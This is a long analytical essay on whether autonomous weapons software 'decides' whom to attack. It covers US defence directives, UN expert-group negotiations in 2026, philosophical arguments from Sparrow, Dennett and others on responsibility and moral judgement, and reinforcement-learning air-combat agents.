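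The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva experts, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise judgement through decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends out the aircraft with an assigned area, period and class of target might therefore satisfy the requirement without seeing the launcher.

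Much of the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons concerns what people do before an attack. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Several kinds of supervised defence against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt, but an armed aircraft that hunted launchers by itself would need both approvals.

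The definition of a mistake also fits this view. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the 2012 version, which defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the human operators did not intend as targets, or that causes unacceptable collateral damage. If the aircraft hits a lorry that its software misclassified as a launcher, the error is the difference between the result and what people intended.

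Outsiders cannot easily check how the reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, which also covers legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an archive of AI laws.

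The targeting doctrine of April 2026 fits this view less easily because it anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's account, the doctrine also warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Yet it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A commander can be answerable for the timing of an attack without having chosen it. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't contain any.

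The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) two months later, on 5 June according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. (The Department of War has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals and which therefore does not include software. AI systems must also be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. A supervised aircraft could meet that standard without anyone approving each attack.

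The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security discussed it, and the 90 days ran out on 3 September. There appears to be no public report of a new directive as of early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say what a new one would change.

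The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and doesn't mention who will authorise their attacks.

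The US Air Force has addressed that question for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to carry weapons and fly alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 and said afterwards, according to the Associated Press, that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft use weapons. Oversight is a weaker term than authorisation because it covers a pilot who approves every missile but also one who watches and can call off a shot. The Pentagon official who commented on the 2026 doctrine went further, saying that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Neither official specified whether a person must approve each individual target or may approve a type of target.

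### Rules that nobody wrote

Neural networks make it harder to say that software executes rules people wrote. When a network only recognises objects, the claim still holds for the last step. Nobody wrote down what separates a launcher from a tanker, but an engineer can write "attack if the score is above 0.9, the object is inside the area and no person is within 200 metres". A learned policy maps sensor data to actions, so the conditions for attacking may not be written down either. After a bad strike, an investigator may find that the only complete description of the rule the aircraft followed is the network's several million parameters.

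Defenders of the view can reply that people can decide on a rule without writing it. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, but the decision is still the doctors'. In the same way, engineers chose the training examples, testers measured the results, officials approved the weapon and a commander used it. They may not have understood the numbers, but they knew and accepted how the weapon behaved.

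This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim to one that people decide by accepting behaviour they have seen in tests. They have then decided only about conditions that resemble the tests. In the drone-radar experiments described earlier, the method that did best in familiar conditions did little better than guessing in woodland. Officials who had seen only the good result would not have chosen how the software would behave among trees. NDTV reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that supplies it, fell out over the company's insistence that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

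The directive deals with part of this problem. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those officials approved. That may work for a weapon that changes every few years. But if engineers updated an autonomous weapon between flights, as they did with the model in Lockheed Martin's F-35 test, senior officials could hardly review every version. Someone would have to judge which changes were substantial, and a small amount of new training data can change a neural network's behavior in ways nobody expects.

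Hand-written software can also behave in ways its programmers didn't expect. An engineer could read the short, clear rule that discards anything smaller than a car and still miss that it discards civilians. Someone who suspects a problem can find that rule by reading the program, but to find the same behavior in a learned policy, they would have to think of the right test and run it.

### Deciding on a class of attacks

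Another objection applies even if every line of the program is hand-written. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes software that selects targets and "decides when and what to strike", and proposes treating such software as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose a commander orders an attack on any launcher of a certain model. There are five in the valley, and the aircraft has one bomb. The commander doesn't know which launcher the aircraft will hit. It seems that the commander has decided on a class of attacks and that something else settles which attack happens.

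A defender of this view might say that people often decide in general terms. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know which soldier a fragment will hit, and we don't say that the fragment decided. That seems right about the fragment. But when a general orders human pilots to destroy launchers in a valley, most of us would say that the general chose the mission and each pilot chose a launcher. If software replaces the pilots, the general knows no more than before about which launchers it will hit. The defender has to say that picking a launcher stops being a decision and becomes mere execution when software does it instead of a pilot.

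This view has some merit, because the pilot understood what was at stake, could have refused, and could stand trial, while software does none of these things. But if those are the reasons for saying that only people decide, then nobody decided, in this demanding sense, to attack one particular launcher rather than another. This matters legally as well as philosophically, because proportionality depends on the particular case. One of the five launchers may be in an empty field and another may have six civilians next to it. A commander who decided only to attack launchers of this class can have weighed the harm near a typical launcher, but not the harm near each one.

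The commander can respond by narrowing the order. "Any launcher of this model in the valley in the next twelve hours" covers many situations the commander has never thought about. Changing it to "any launcher of this model on this stretch of track in the next ten minutes, provided nobody is within 200 metres" leaves few of them. The objection is much weaker when the order has limits like these and the sensors can apply them.

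However, tight limits remove much of the reason for having such an aircraft. A mobile launcher can leave a short stretch of track in a few minutes. Majumdar reports that the military case for full autonomy rests on the expectation that opponents such as China and Russia would attack the data links between an aircraft and its operators. An aircraft built for that kind of war would need broad orders, and its commander could not update them after launch.

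### Whether anyone is responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft with advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. Its sensors and software work properly, and it attacks for reasons of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asked who could be held responsible for such deaths, and argued that war can be fought justly only if someone can be.

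One could blame the programmers if the aircraft attacks the wrong people, but if they warned the military that this might happen, the users accepted the risk. A system that learns and makes its own choices will also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thought blaming them for those things would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

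The commander is a more natural person to blame. But Sparrow argued that the more freely the machine picks its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it attacks, and the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who can act outside their commander's control but are not fully responsible for what they do.

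The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for deploying the system. Majumdar, for example, wrote that responsibility would ultimately fall on whoever authorised the weapon's use, much as it does with crewed weapons. This is fair if the commander knew the risks. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is to blame when it bites a child, even though they didn't choose which child it would bite and couldn't have predicted it. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought that it treats the machine as an ordinary weapon that sometimes misses, and so denies that the machine really chooses its targets.

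Sparrow's argument needs an aircraft independent enough to relieve its commander of blame but unable to bear any itself. Someone who believes that software only executes rules can reply that the aircraft either has reasons of its own, in which case it may deserve blame, or has none, in which case its behaviour traces back to people's choices. Michael Robillard takes roughly the second position in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). Child soldiers suggest that an agent can have that much independence and still be unable to bear blame, but today's target recognition software doesn't seem to be an example, since it has no view about whether guarding prisoners is worthwhile.

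A more modest version of Sparrow's worry requires only that the machine be unpredictable, not that it have reasons. Suppose the aircraft passes its tests and the commander follows every procedure, but the aircraft then attacks a school bus because of a pattern in the training data that nobody noticed. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court might convict nobody. The country that sent the aircraft could still owe compensation, but that is different from holding a person responsible.

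A court may also convict nobody when a pilot makes an honest mistake, but it can ask what the pilot saw and whether a reasonable pilot would have fired. With an autonomous aircraft, it would have to examine choices that many people made months apart, including those who picked the training pictures, wrote the test plan, approved the weapon and set the search area. Each of them may have acted sensibly on the information they had.

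Holding the commander responsible for a mistaken identification is an adequate solution only if the commander could have foreseen the mistake. A commander who sends the software into woodland, knowing it has never been tested there, is plainly to blame. A commander who was given only a single accuracy figure, without the conditions under which it was measured, can accept the blame but had little chance of preventing the mistake.

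## The view that selecting a target is already a decision

Even if a court could hold the commander responsible for a bad strike, something else may have chosen the object the aircraft hit. On a second view, whatever determines which object a weapon strikes, and when and where, has made the decision, whether or not it understands anything or could stand trial.

In the valley with five launchers, the commander's order is the same whichever one the aircraft attacks, so the order can't explain why the bomb fell beside six civilians instead of in an empty field. To find out, an investigator has to look at what the sensors picked up and how the software processed it. With different software and the same order, the aircraft might have destroyed a different launcher.

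The argument applies however engineers built the software. A hand-entered library of radar signals can determine which target a weapon strikes, just as a neural network can. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept that the software executes rules and still say that it decides.

### The argument from critical functions

The best-known terms for this view come from the ICRC, which calls selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions" and separates them from other tasks a machine might do by itself, such as taking off or navigating. A fixed gun that fires at whatever trips its sensor has autonomy in its critical functions, but an aircraft that crosses a continent alone and then waits for a person to pick the target does not. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records an expert meeting on these functions, where speakers discussed weapons already in use, including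 a computer-run defence against rockets and mortar shells.

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC argued roughly that such a weapon, once activated, strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the person who activated it does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

People who say that software only executes rules can accept all of this as a description of how the weapons work. But it answers their challenge to say where, between a Tomahawk and an aircraft with a neural network, execution turns into decision. The line falls at Tacit Rainbow, a missile that circled over an area until a radar transmitted, because the crew that launched it, unlike a crew that programs a bunker into a Tomahawk, could not name the object it would hit.

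The United States made a similar distinction in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva experts, using the example of a hypothetical missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks. If the operator picks out one tank and fires at it, the US military calls the missile semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find a tank, it may count as autonomous. The US delegation used the example to suggest that the concern may be about how people use a weapon rather than the type of weapon.

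The argument shows that the operator did not choose the particular target, but it doesn't follow that the software did. Few people would say that a landmine chooses the lorry that sets it off, or that a shell fragment chooses whom it hits. Perhaps nobody and nothing chose the target. This gap is not a serious problem for the ICRC, because its concern is mainly legal. People have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that is hard when they don't know what the weapon will attack.

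### Which part of the work the weapon does

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, looks more closely at what the operator does not do. He splits the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks and illustrates them with Harpy, the Israeli weapon that searches an area for radar transmissions and dives when it finds a match.

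| Task | When a person picks the target in advance | When Harpy finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather information about the object | People | The weapon |
| Assess how reliable the information is | People | The weapon, to a standard that people set |
| Establish that the object is a lawful target | People | People, in advance, for hostile radars as a class |
| Confirm that this object is the one to attack | People | The weapon |

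The last task matters most to Sari because the duty concerns a specific object. Agreeing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. He thinks the weapon does even more of this task in the case of SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that learns before a strike what types of target look like. It relies on visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and it has to track the object from detection to impact.

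This supports the view that the weapon does something the operator has not done. But Sari would resist calling it *the* decision. He describes selection as a process with many stages, in which people choose the criteria, build the profile and set the level of confidence. On his account, "the machine selected the target" and "people selected the target" both leave out part of the process. That seems right, although people only narrow the list of possible targets before launch, and the weapon then reduces it to one.

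Sari also thinks the ICRC's legal position is inconsistent. The ICRC treats the attack as starting when users activate the weapon, and requires them to satisfy themselves at that moment that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari replies that there is not yet any specific object to verify. If people must make every legal judgement before activation but cannot finish verifying a target until afterwards, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully, yet the ICRC wants to ban only some of them.

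The ICRC would presumably answer with its strict limits on target types, area and duration. A commander who has confirmed that an enemy radar is the only large object in a stretch of desert has arguably verified the one target the weapon could find. Sari's objection is much stronger in a valley with farm traffic, where he sees three options. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessments itself, though it is widely agreed that current systems cannot assess proportionality. Or it can break off whenever the attack might harm civilians or their property, which would make the weapon much less useful.

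### The intentional stance and the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to argue from "the operator did not choose" to "the software did". In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone. We can rely on its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do what makes sense given them. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance.

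People use the intentional stance on chess programs all the time. Someone playing against a good one asks what its best move would be and expects it to make that move, without trying to work out the state of its circuits, which they couldn't do anyway. Dennett argued that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and goals, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

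A launcher driver who wants to survive will do best to assume that the aircraft is looking for launchers, that it takes long vehicles with a tube on the back to be launchers, and that it will attack the best match it can see. The driver might therefore park under trees and leave a dummy in the open. If these assumptions keep predicting what the aircraft does, Dennett's test implies that it chooses its targets in the same sense that a chess program chooses its moves.

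The usual objection is that a thermostat would then decide too. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, wants it to be at 20 degrees, and so chooses to turn on the heating. The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted this in 1979 and credited thermostats with three possible beliefs, namely that the room is too hot, too cold or about right. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that a theory of mind is wrong if it doesn't distinguish minds from thermostats. The objection is a problem for anyone worried about weapons, because if a thermostat decides, so does a landmine, and saying that an aircraft decides is no longer much of a warning.

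Dennett's reply was that the stance has to improve our predictions. It adds nothing for a simple thermostat, because the rule "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" is enough to predict everything the device will do. If engineers give the device more ways to sense the room and more ways to warm it, such as closing windows or ordering fuel, describing it in terms of beliefs and goals becomes increasingly useful. Dennett saw no sharp point at which a device starts to have real beliefs. On this account, a landmine is close to the thermostat, Harpy is somewhat further along, and an aircraft that compares five launchers and picks a route to one of them is further still.

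This is a good reply, but it makes deciding a matter of degree and seems to make it depend on who is predicting. An engineer who has read Harpy's signal library can predict its attacks from the design alone, while the crew of the enemy radar can't and may do better by treating the weapon as a hunter. It would be odd if the same weapon counted as deciding from the crew's point of view but as only executing rules from the engineer's. Dennett would say the pattern the crew relies on is really there and the engineer can see it too, just as an engineer who wrote a chess program still predicts its moves by asking which move is best.

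The stance also has limits as an argument about war. It supports the thin sense of "decide" and explains why that sense is more useful for an aircraft than for a thermostat, but it can't show that the aircraft understands what death is or that anyone could fairly punish it. Someone who thinks deciding requires those things can accept all of Dennett's predictions and still say that the aircraft only behaves as if it decides.

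### Learned policies in air combat

The view that people decide by writing the rules is hard to defend for learned policies, such as those in software that has learned to fly and fight.

Engineers usually train such software, called an agent, by reinforcement learning. Training starts in a simulator. Many times a second, the agent receives numbers such as its own speed and height and the position of the other aircraft, and outputs commands for the controls. The simulator calculates what happens next, and a scoring rule gives the agent a reward, perhaps a few points for being behind the opponent and a large penalty for hitting the ground. At first the agent flies more or less at random. Over a huge number of simulated fights, a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely.

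The agent is trying to maximise the total reward over time, usually in the form

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and *γ* a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. That is enough for an agent to give up a good position now in exchange for a better one later, which is what a pilot does in many manoeuvres.

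People write the simulator and the scoring rule, but not instructions such as "when the opponent turns left, climb and roll over the top". If the agent does this, it is because similar actions scored well in training. In August 2020 an agent built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The result overstated the agent's ability, because it had its opponent's exact position at all times. But its tactics plainly did not come from a pilot's manual, since it relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

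DARPA and the US Air Force then put agents of this kind into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. They announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. Officials would not say which side won. Flights continued in 2024, including the one Frank Kendall joined as a passenger.

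In a 2026 test, an agent used live infrared (heat) data to complete 27 intercepts in eight flights. Another test flight followed on an F-16 in July 2026. Safety pilots were aboard in these tests and could take over the controls.

Intercepting another aircraft means steering into position on it, which is different from authorising a shot. In the X-62A dogfights, people had also chosen the opposing aircraft beforehand. The agents chose only how to fly, so the tests are weak evidence about software that chooses whom to attack. The tests do show that learned manoeuvres can work outside a simulator, which was uncertain in 2020.

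An agent whose training also covered when to fire and at what would be a harder case. The scoring rule used to train it would usually leave a lot open, even though people wrote that rule and a defender of the view that people decide could call it the real rule. Engineers can train two agents with the same scoring rule, starting from different random weights, and get two that score about equally well but fly quite differently. If one would fire at the nearer of two aircraft and the other at the faster, nothing the engineers wrote explains the difference. The engineers are then in much the same position as the commander whose order covered all five launchers.

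If engineers freeze the weights after training, the agent only performs a fixed calculation. In that sense it executes a rule as strictly as any software library does. This suggests that "it executes" and "it chooses" are often both true of the same process. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person chose the particular result, which is often not the case for a learned policy.

### How the Geneva experts characterised these weapons

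Diplomats in Geneva had to describe the weapons they were discussing without settling whether the software decides. The draft of 18 December 2025 used the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage", and specified that a weapon still fits the description if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without that clause, a government could have argued that an operator who typed "missile launchers" into a menu had already selected the target, and hardly any weapon would have fit the description.

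In the same draft, the GGE on LAWS avoided saying that weapons decide, using the word "decisions" only for what people do. It agreed with the Pentagon's manual that the law imposes obligations "not on machines". It also wanted states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning in real time. This would rule out some agents that keep learning in flight, but probably not one whose training ended before take-off.

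By the final session, the clause on target parameters had a second sentence, which excluded weapons that attack targets people have already picked. Delegations argued over where to put the word "specific". The chair proposed "specific group of targets", but a United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh said a "specific group" might still let the weapon pick individuals out of a broader category, whereas in a "group of specific targets" a person has determined each one. South Korea thought moving the word would make it redundant.

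Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan had a different worry, that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon flies. A weapon sent against a known group of launchers might arrive an hour later, after the launchers have left and a column of lorries has taken their place. Brazil wanted the exclusion to take account of the time and circumstances of the attack. The ICRC (2026) had warned states before the session not to weaken or narrow the characterisation.

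The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept his own wording. On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, he explained for the record how to read paragraph 25 of the final text. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it applies to a weapon based on what the weapon can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. He said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. An order to hit the three launchers parked at a crossroads would fit this definition, unlike an order to hit any launcher in the valley.

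This comes close to the view that selecting a target is already a decision. The group based its distinction on whether the weapon itself works out which object to strike, and did not distinguish between hand-written and learned software. But the emphasis on capability is hard to apply to the American example of the tank-hunting missile, which can always find a tank by itself, even when the operator has picked one. The chair said only that the two sentences must be read together and consistently, so governments could still disagree about whether the missile is a lethal autonomous weapon in that case.

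The group adopted the report by consensus, which required concessions. (The chair dated the adoption to Friday 4 September, but delegates had stopped the clock, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put it on Saturday.) Human Rights Watch notes that the final version dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, and to ethical considerations. The omission of design and development matters for learned policies because people influence such a policy mostly while designing and training it.

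Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It said that references to human control create no new legal standards and don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November. According to A News, the experts are to spend their two extra years developing an instrument and recommending whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

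Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article based partly on The Guardian, says that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks. It lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

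Another United Nations transcript covers a preparatory meeting in September, where several governments had explained their positions. Russia said that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new bans, and that the weapons could reduce harm. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and preserved the consensus. China supported developing rules within the treaty, through a mandate acceptable to everyone.

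Almost all of these governments refer to human control, but they mean different things by it. Bangladesh wants a person to determine each target. Under Russia's approach, a state could decide for itself that a commander who orders an attack on any launcher in the valley has exercised enough control. Nothing in the November mandate prevents a state from doing so while the experts work.

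## The view that combat judgement cannot be programmed

Some of the firmest opponents of autonomous weapons agree with the Pentagon's lawyers that software does not judge anything. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) describes a care home whose owner turns down the heating to save money, and elderly residents fall ill. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Sharkey points out that we wouldn't call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision when they had it installed. He thinks the same is true of an armed robot that follows its instructions.

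The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* concludes that the person using the weapon must make the judgement, which can happen before launch. Sharkey concludes that nobody should leave an attack to a machine if the attack requires judgement as it happens. He and others support this with several arguments, which people often treat as one even though one can fail while another succeeds.

### Whether moral judgement fits in a list of rules

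Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, begin with an argument about rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, sets it out roughly like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
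2. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

To reach a conclusion about war, the three philosophers need one more premise, that whatever chooses to kill must be capable of moral judgement. They take it from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight.

The second step relies on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that applying rules of conduct mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however carefully someone writes them. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement depends on general principles at all.

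The launcher illustrates McDowell's point, because each sensible correction to a rule for attacking it creates another bad case. Suppose an engineer writes "attack only if no person is within 200 metres". Launchers have crews, so this rule protects nearly every launcher in use. Changing "person" to "civilian" solves that problem, but the aircraft will then hold fire because of one shepherd 190 metres away while the launcher prepares to hit a city. Adding an exception for launchers about to fire allows an attack beside a full school.

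Examples like these suggest that any list will sometimes give the wrong answer, but they don't show that it will do so often, or that a pilot would do better. A weapon doesn't need rules for the whole of morality, because few of the hard cases can arise on an empty desert track at night. Engineers can also program the aircraft to hold fire whenever the rules don't clearly cover the situation. Most of its moral mistakes would then be failures to attack, although civilians can also die as a result of these if the missile reaches the city.

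### Systems that learn from examples

The first step is more doubtful. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a programmer who uses machine learning doesn't have to state any moral principles. Engineers could in theory train a network on thousands of past attacks that people had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the network would learn its own way to tell them apart.

A defender of the argument could answer that a trained network is still a finite set of numbers and operations, so its judgement has been codified after all. But if that counts as codifying, the second step becomes much harder to believe. McDowell denied that people could write good judgement down as rules to apply mechanically, but he didn't show that a finite physical process can't have it, and the human brain appears to be such a process. The argument needs a single meaning of "codify" that makes both steps true,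 but the first step is plausible if the word covers anything a computer can run, and the second if it covers only principles that people can state.

Purves and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers can't reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions because computers work from explicit instructions. His argument was more convincing when AI researchers mostly wrote rules by hand. ChatGPT can respond to a wide range of requests that no programmer anticipated. This shows that software can do things its programmers couldn't spell out, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT has moral judgement.

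Learning has its own difficulty because somebody has to supply the right answers. A person labelling a picture "launcher" or "lorry" can walk up to the vehicle and check. There is no similar way to check whether four civilian deaths were excessive, and experienced officers may disagree. The network would learn whatever pattern there was in its labellers' opinions. It would also be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones that worried McDowell.

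This is a good reason not to trust current systems with such judgements. But it depends on how well a particular system copes with new cases, which can change. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", and they don't seem to have one against systems that learn.

Bellaby also concludes in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because their code restricts them. He worries that machine learning leaves people responsible for weapons they no longer control. If he is right, machine learning weakens the argument about rules but worsens the accountability problem.

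### Recognising civilians and their intentions

Sharkey's case, which he had also made in 2010, is more practical. He says robots lack three things needed to comply with the duty of distinction: sensors that can separate civilians from combatants, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer can turn into code, and the common sense to understand their surroundings.

According to Sharkey, the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the meaning of "civilian" to common sense. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, so a programmer who looks up one term must then look up the other. Objects can also be hard to identify. Harpy checks whether a radar is friendly, but it cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

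Engineers could train a neural network on pictures of civilians and fighters without defining either, but the difference between them is often one of intention, which may not be visible. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) says a soldier has to understand the intentions behind people's actions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant. In its example, a mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. The soldier may recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine may register only a running person and two armed people.

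Human Rights Watch concluded that a robot could not understand such intentions, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. People infer intentions from outward signs such as movement, expression and setting, and software might learn to do the same. The comparison also depends on whom the software replaces, since a soldier at a checkpoint can hear the mother shouting and a pilot several kilometres up cannot.

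The law also solves part of the problem with definitions. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A program could apply this rule crudely by counting everyone it detects as a civilian. It would be useless against infantry, but it could still attack an unattended launcher in an empty field. The lack of a definition is therefore a more serious problem for weapons that target people than for those that target vehicles.

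In *Cutting the Cord* (2014), Rob Trsek, a US Air Force officer who had flown F-15s, made a similar distinction. He accepted that a machine might not be able to tell a terrorist in ordinary clothes from a civilian in pyjamas, but he thought machines could identify "things", such as tanks and fighter aircraft. Like Majumdar, he noted that fighter pilots already fire at distant aircraft on electronic identification alone. The pilot can't see anyone's face in those cases, so a machine that can't read expressions is at no disadvantage.

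That works better for air combat than for the launcher. Trsek's other example was attacks on ground targets that staff have already checked and approved, usually at fixed locations. Staff can check a bunker in advance, but they couldn't have checked for the six civilians, who arrived after the satellite picture was taken.

Sharkey's argument is partly a prediction. He suspected that telling people apart as well as humans do might be computationally intractable, meaning that it would take more computation than is practical on any computer. In a footnote, he added that as a scientist he couldn't exclude a surprise. *Warfare* still leaves open whether machines will ever meet the law's requirements.

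### Weighing civilian lives against military advantage

Even if the aircraft could recognise the six civilians, it would still need a way to decide what to do about them. Sharkey separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing a weapon and an aim point that reduce civilian harm, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In his example, an attack near a school might kill 50 of the 200 children there, when a different bomb would have killed them all. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Sharkey calls this a qualitative and subjective decision that only accountable commanders should make.

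Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2022) that the law is harder to program than it looks. He compares legal rules with computer commands. A command such as "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" specifies exactly when to act and what to do. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires forces operating at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How strict that rule is depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", which communities may use differently. Schieman regards whether machines can follow such rules as an empirical question, but thinks people underestimate the difficulty because they understand rules so easily themselves.

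Trsek takes the opposite approach. Pilots may consult their own consciences, he says, but legally they only have to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If officers can express those rules in measurable terms, a machine can follow them. A staff officer could replace "excessive" with "more than three expected civilian deaths", but choosing that number is itself the judgement, and the officer has to make it without knowing how much destroying the launcher will matter at the time of the strike.

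It is also unclear what it would mean for software to be good at this. There may be a right answer about the launcher that people find hard to work out, and software might eventually work it out better than they do. Or the right answer may just be whatever a conscientious commander would conclude, in which case software could match good commanders but could hardly outperform them.

### Acting for the right reasons

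In their second argument, Purves and colleagues grant that the machine might behave perfectly. Suppose the aircraft attacks launchers only when a good commander would, and spares everyone a good commander would spare. They still object:

1. Those who choose to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because this takes attitudes such as belief, which it doesn't have.
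3. So when a machine chooses whom to kill, something is wrong even if it chooses correctly.

They support the first premise with two hypothetical soldiers. One is a racist who fights because he wants to kill members of a group he hates, but who kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who follows every rule, although moral reasons mean nothing to him. The three philosophers expect us to feel uneasy about sending either man to war, and think we should feel the same about sending a machine, which resembles the sociopath.

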